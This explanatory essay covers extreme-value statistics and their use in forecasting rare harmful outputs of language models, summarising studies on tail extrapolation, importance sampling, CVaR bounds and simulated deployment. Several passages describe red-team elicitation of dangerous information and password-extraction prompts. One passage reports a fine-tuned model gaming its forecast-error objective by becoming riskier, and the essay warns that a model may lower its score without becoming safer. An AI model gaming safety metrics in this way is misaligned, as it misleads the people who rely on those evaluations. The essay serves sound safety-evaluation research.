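(1 − S(x))ⁿ ≈ exp(−n · S(x)).

As n grows, x has to move with it so that n · S(x) settles at a fixed value. Three examples give the three possible limits:

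- For an exponential loss with mean 1, set x = ln n + y. Then n · S(x) = e^(−y), and the limit is exp(−e^(−y)), the Gumbel distribution.
- For a power law, set x = n^(1/α) · y. Then n · S(x) = y^(−α), and the limit is exp(−y^(−α)), the Fréchet distribution.
- For a loss spread evenly between 0 and 1, set x = 1 − y/n. Then n · S(x) = y, and the limit is exp(−y). This belongs to the Weibull type, which covers losses that have a largest possible value and thin out towards it like a power.

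By the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, if the largest loss has a limiting distribution after such shifting and rescaling, the limit belongs to one of these three types. The Gumbel type includes both light-tailed losses, such as normal and exponential, and heavy-tailed ones, such as log-normal, so the three types do not match the division into light and heavy tails.

For a loss of the Gumbel type, ln S(x) is close to a straight line over a short stretch of the tail, though it is exactly straight only for an exponential tail. Suppose a tester draws a line through the levels that one loss in 100 and one loss in 1,000 exceed, and extends it to one in 100,000. For normal losses, the line gives 4.6, slightly above the true level of 4.3. For the power law with exponent 3, the line gives 21, but the true level is 46.

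### From hundreds of test queries to 90,000

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses such a line to forecast failures of language models. A model's answers to the same query vary, so a query that produced a safe answer once may produce a harmful one the next time. The paper defines a query's elicitation probability p as the probability that one sampled output shows the unwanted behaviour. This is more informative than a single pass or fail because p measures how close a query comes to failure even if no test has yet failed.

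They transform p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which is −2.6 for a probability of one in a million, −1.5 for 1% and 0.37 for 50%. The score grows without limit as p approaches 1, so a line through the scores can never forecast a probability above 1. The forecast takes four steps:

1. Compute ψ for every test query.
2. Take the ten highest scores and estimate, from their ranks, the share S of all queries that score at least as high.
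3. Fit a straight line ln S = aψ + b to these ten points by least squares. The slope a is negative.
4. Set S = 1/n and solve for ψ, which gives −(ln n + b)/a. This is the score that one query in n exceeds, and it serves as the forecast for the worst of n queries.

A straight line in ψ means that −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose one query in 100 has a p above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a p above 10⁻⁴. Here −ln p falls by a third. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in n, the worst of 100,000 queries has a p of about 1.7%, and the worst of ten million has a p of about 16%.

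In the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 queries requesting dangerous information on each of 19 topics. For four models, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They measured p as the probability of one specific harmful output, because computing it takes only one pass through the model. Their method fits a line to the ten highest test scores, and they compared its forecasts with those of a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the test scores.

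| Forecast quantity | Average error of the straight line, in powers of ten | Average error of the log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p among n queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries with p above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Probability of at least one harmful output, sampling once per query | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the highest p, the line underestimated the risk 34% of the time, and the log-normal fit did so 72% of the time. Most queries are far from causing a failure, so a fit to all the scores mainly describes harmless queries. Larger test sets improved the line's forecasts but hardly changed the log-normal ones.

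An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, yet 72% of the line's forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of more than a thousand on average. The errors are large partly because the slope is estimated from only ten points. By the standard-error calculation for the Hill estimator, even the best such estimate has an error of about 30%, and extrapolation magnifies it.

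In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues estimated p by sampling at least 100 outputs for each query and checking them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest p would exceed one half. In another experiment, they varied the instructions given to a model and measured how often it chose a misaligned action in multiple-choice questions. The average error was 0.06 powers of ten for the line and 0.12 for the log-normal fit.

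All these forecasts assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study users who adapt to the model or new uses that arise after release. Their simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would have cost too much. They expect the method to extend to such scales but did not test this.

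### When the straight line fails

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analyse where the forecast's errors come from. For the highest deployment score, they find three main sources:

- **Rank noise.** A line through the top scores has to guess how rare each one is from its rank, and the true rarity is random. This error has the same distribution for every model, up to a scale factor. With ten points and the usual way of assigning ranks, it makes forecasts too high on average.
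- **Curvature.** If the tail is lighter than exponential, the line is too high. If it is heavier, the line is too low.
- **Missing kinds of input.** If a rare and dangerous kind of query appears in deployment but not in the test, the line describes only the other queries and is too low.

The last source is the hardest to detect. It is the same kind of mixture that prevents any test from certifying a tail.

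The line also failed on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's response began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

They address this by changing the model instead of the forecaster. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, and train the model to reduce the squared error of the forecast from the test set to the deployment. A model could reduce this error by becoming riskier, for example by raising its test scores until they predict a bad deployment. In a run without protection against this, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure on new inputs rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Their main method therefore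 uses a score's gradient only when following it would lower that score.

They tested the method on a language model that had to keep a password secret, with a small share of prompts optimised to extract it. On passwords not used in training, the method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Training the model only to lower its risk, or correcting the forecast afterwards, reduced the error by a factor of less than 6. The method also lowered the highest probability of leaking the password by about 40 powers of ten. In a navigation game with rare layouts full of traps, it reduced the forecast error by a factor of 14, about the same as the 15 from training the agent directly for higher reward.

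A version that changes the model as little as possible cut the squared error by a factor of 4.4 on passwords and 3.2 on the toxic prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that a model may learn to lower its score without becoming safer. The score covered only the first token of a reply, so they also sampled 8,064 longer replies to look for later leaks. The original model leaked the password in 388 of these replies and the fine-tuned model in none. Their models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the training needs scores for a deployment-sized set of inputs.

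### Measuring one rare probability

The forecast takes p as given, but measuring p takes many samples when harmful outputs are rare, and a single answer per query can miss them. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful queries to five models trained to refuse them. When each model gave only its most likely answer, between 0.3% and 16.6% of the queries produced a harmful output. When each model's answers were sampled 10,000 times per query, between 17.9% and 99.5% of the queries produced at least one.

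A behaviour with a probability of one in 10,000 would appear in a sample of 500 answers only about 5% of the time. Angell and colleagues instead use importance sampling. They sample from an altered model that produces harmful outputs more often, then weight each output by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one, which makes the estimate correct on average. This method matched estimates from 10,000 direct samples with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Some of their estimates are as low as 10⁻¹², which is too low to check with 10,000 direct samples.

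They also found that harmless-looking rewordings of a query could change p by several powers of ten. To test forecasts, they randomly assigned 30% of 7,725 reworded queries to a test set and the rest to a simulated deployment. Estimates from the test set accurately predicted how likely the worst deployment query was to exceed various thresholds. The extrapolation was mild, since the deployment was just over twice the size of the test set and contained rewordings of the same original queries.

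Importance sampling as used here requires access to the model's internals. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only the model's responses. The paper measures two costly behaviours, extremely long responses and endless repetition, on prompts built from random token sequences. The method approaches a rare event in steps. It keeps the worst 10% of 1,000 prompts, makes small random changes to them, accepting only those that keep a prompt above the cutoff for that 10%, and repeats this on the new set. The probability of the rare event is the product of the shares kept at each step.

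For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the successive thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and the target was 20,000. At each threshold, 10% of the responses that had passed the previous one continued, and about a third of those that passed the last threshold reached the target, which gives a probability of 3.4 × 10⁻⁴. This estimate took 3,700 responses, and the same number of direct samples would contain about one such event. For GPT-5.4 at its highest effort, the probability was 1.3%. In four comparisons on cases common enough for direct sampling, the average estimates fell within the direct method's 95% intervals.

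With the same random prompts, the probability of a response of at least 20,000 tokens ranged from 0.13% to 100% across ten open-weight models. Using a different model to build the prompts changed the probability of a behaviour by a factor of up to about 60, so Eshra and colleagues present their figures as a common basis for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use.

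According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), forecasting from the highest scores helps to anticipate when failures will appear at scale, while rare-event sampling estimates the probability of one specified event.

### The mean of the worst losses

The largest loss is noisy, so a tester may prefer a measure that uses more of the tail. The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which comes from finance, is the mean of the worst fraction f of losses. For f = 1%, it is 2.7 for a standard normal loss, 5.6 for an exponential loss with mean 1 and 7.0 for the Pareto loss with exponent 3. For f = 0.1%, the values are 3.4, 7.9 and 15.

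CVaR can also be written as the smallest value, over all thresholds t, of

t + E[(X − t)₊]/f,

where (X − t)₊ is the excess of X over t, or zero if X is below t. The best t is the level that a fraction f of losses exceeds. For a fixed t, estimating this expression only requires an average, so the earlier bounds apply, but every error in the average is divided by f.

*Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) held that exponential bounds for CVaR require a tail that is not heavy. Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla (2019), in *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation*, obtained an exponential bound for heavy tails by discarding losses above a slowly rising cutoff. It requires some moment above the first to be finite. For sub-exponential losses, their bound has the usual quadratic exponent for small errors and a linear one for large errors. The constants in these bounds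 depend on the distribution, so a tester cannot compute an error bar directly from the bounds.

Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, determine how fast the error can shrink when E[X^(1+ε)] is at most M, for some ε between 0 and 1. They combine truncation with median-of-means, and the error is then, up to constants and logarithms,

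(1/f) · M^(1/(1+ε)) · n^(−ε/(1+ε)).

They also prove a matching lower bound, so the factor 1/f is unavoidable. If fewer than a fraction f of losses are above zero and the rest are zero, CVaR is exactly the mean divided by f. When a sample misses a rare loss, the resulting error is therefore 1/f times as large for CVaR as for the mean. Moving from the worst 5% to the worst 1% multiplies the error by five, and offsetting this takes 25 times as many losses if the variance is finite, or 125 times as many if ε = 0.5. If some of the data are corrupted, their estimator has a further error that does not shrink with more data.

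Without truncation, CVaR estimates can be far too high. Mulumudi and colleagues state an error bar for the plain estimate that grows only with a power of ln(1/δ), but this cannot hold in general. Take a loss that is 580 with probability 1/580² and 0 otherwise, so that E[X²] = 1. With 10,000 losses, f = 5% and δ = 0.001, their formula gives a bar of 1.10. A single nonzero loss raises the estimate to 1.16, while the true CVaR is 0.03, so the error of about 1.13 exceeds the bar. About 2.9% of samples contain a nonzero loss, so the bar fails about 29 times as often as δ allows.

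Choosing between models by their estimated CVaR can also be unstable. Mulumudi and colleagues construct two models, one better by a fixed margin, whose losses have a finite moment of order 1+ε but none higher. On a test of n inputs, the probability that a single input decides which model looks better is at least n^(−ε), up to constants and logarithms. For ε = 0.5, this lower bound falls only about tenfold when the test becomes 100 times larger.

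### Guarantees, extrapolations and stress tests

A guarantee bounds the failure rate with a stated confidence, and for a yes-or-no failure it needs no assumption about the tail. It requires independent test inputs drawn from the same distribution as those in deployment. Its weakness is that it can take many tests. By the rule of three, a thousand runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 3,000 per million uses. To show with 95% confidence that a million uses have at least a 95% chance of producing no failures, a tester needs about 58 million runs without a failure.

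OpenAI has tried to make test inputs more like real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take de-identified conversations from an earlier model's deployment and have the new model write the next response. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents the method as an addition to targeted evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures. Realistic inputs make a failure rate more meaningful, but they do not reduce the number of tests needed. Eshra and colleagues note that the method loses resolution when events are sufficiently rare.

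Extrapolation can forecast failures at scales larger than the test because it uses how close each input came to failure. It assumes that the tail keeps its shape and that the test contains every important kind of input. It can help decide, for example, which of two models needs more testing or whether a risk is likely to grow quickly with use. It cannot support a claim that failures will stay below a limit with 99% confidence, because the straight-line forecasts have no confidence parameter δ and were too low about a third of the time even when test and deployment inputs came from the same source.

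A stress test searches for failures directly, for example by optimising prompts until the model misbehaves. Finding a failure proves that it is possible, whatever the shape of the tail. But Jones and colleagues point out that a search may find failures too rare to occur in use, and may miss others because it tried the wrong inputs. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence of safety.

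A stress test is most useful for finding the kinds of input that a random test lacks. Adding those inputs to the test set does not by itself fix a forecast, because the set then overrepresents them. To estimate the probability of failure, the tester also needs to know how often users will send such inputs, which a search for failures does not measure.
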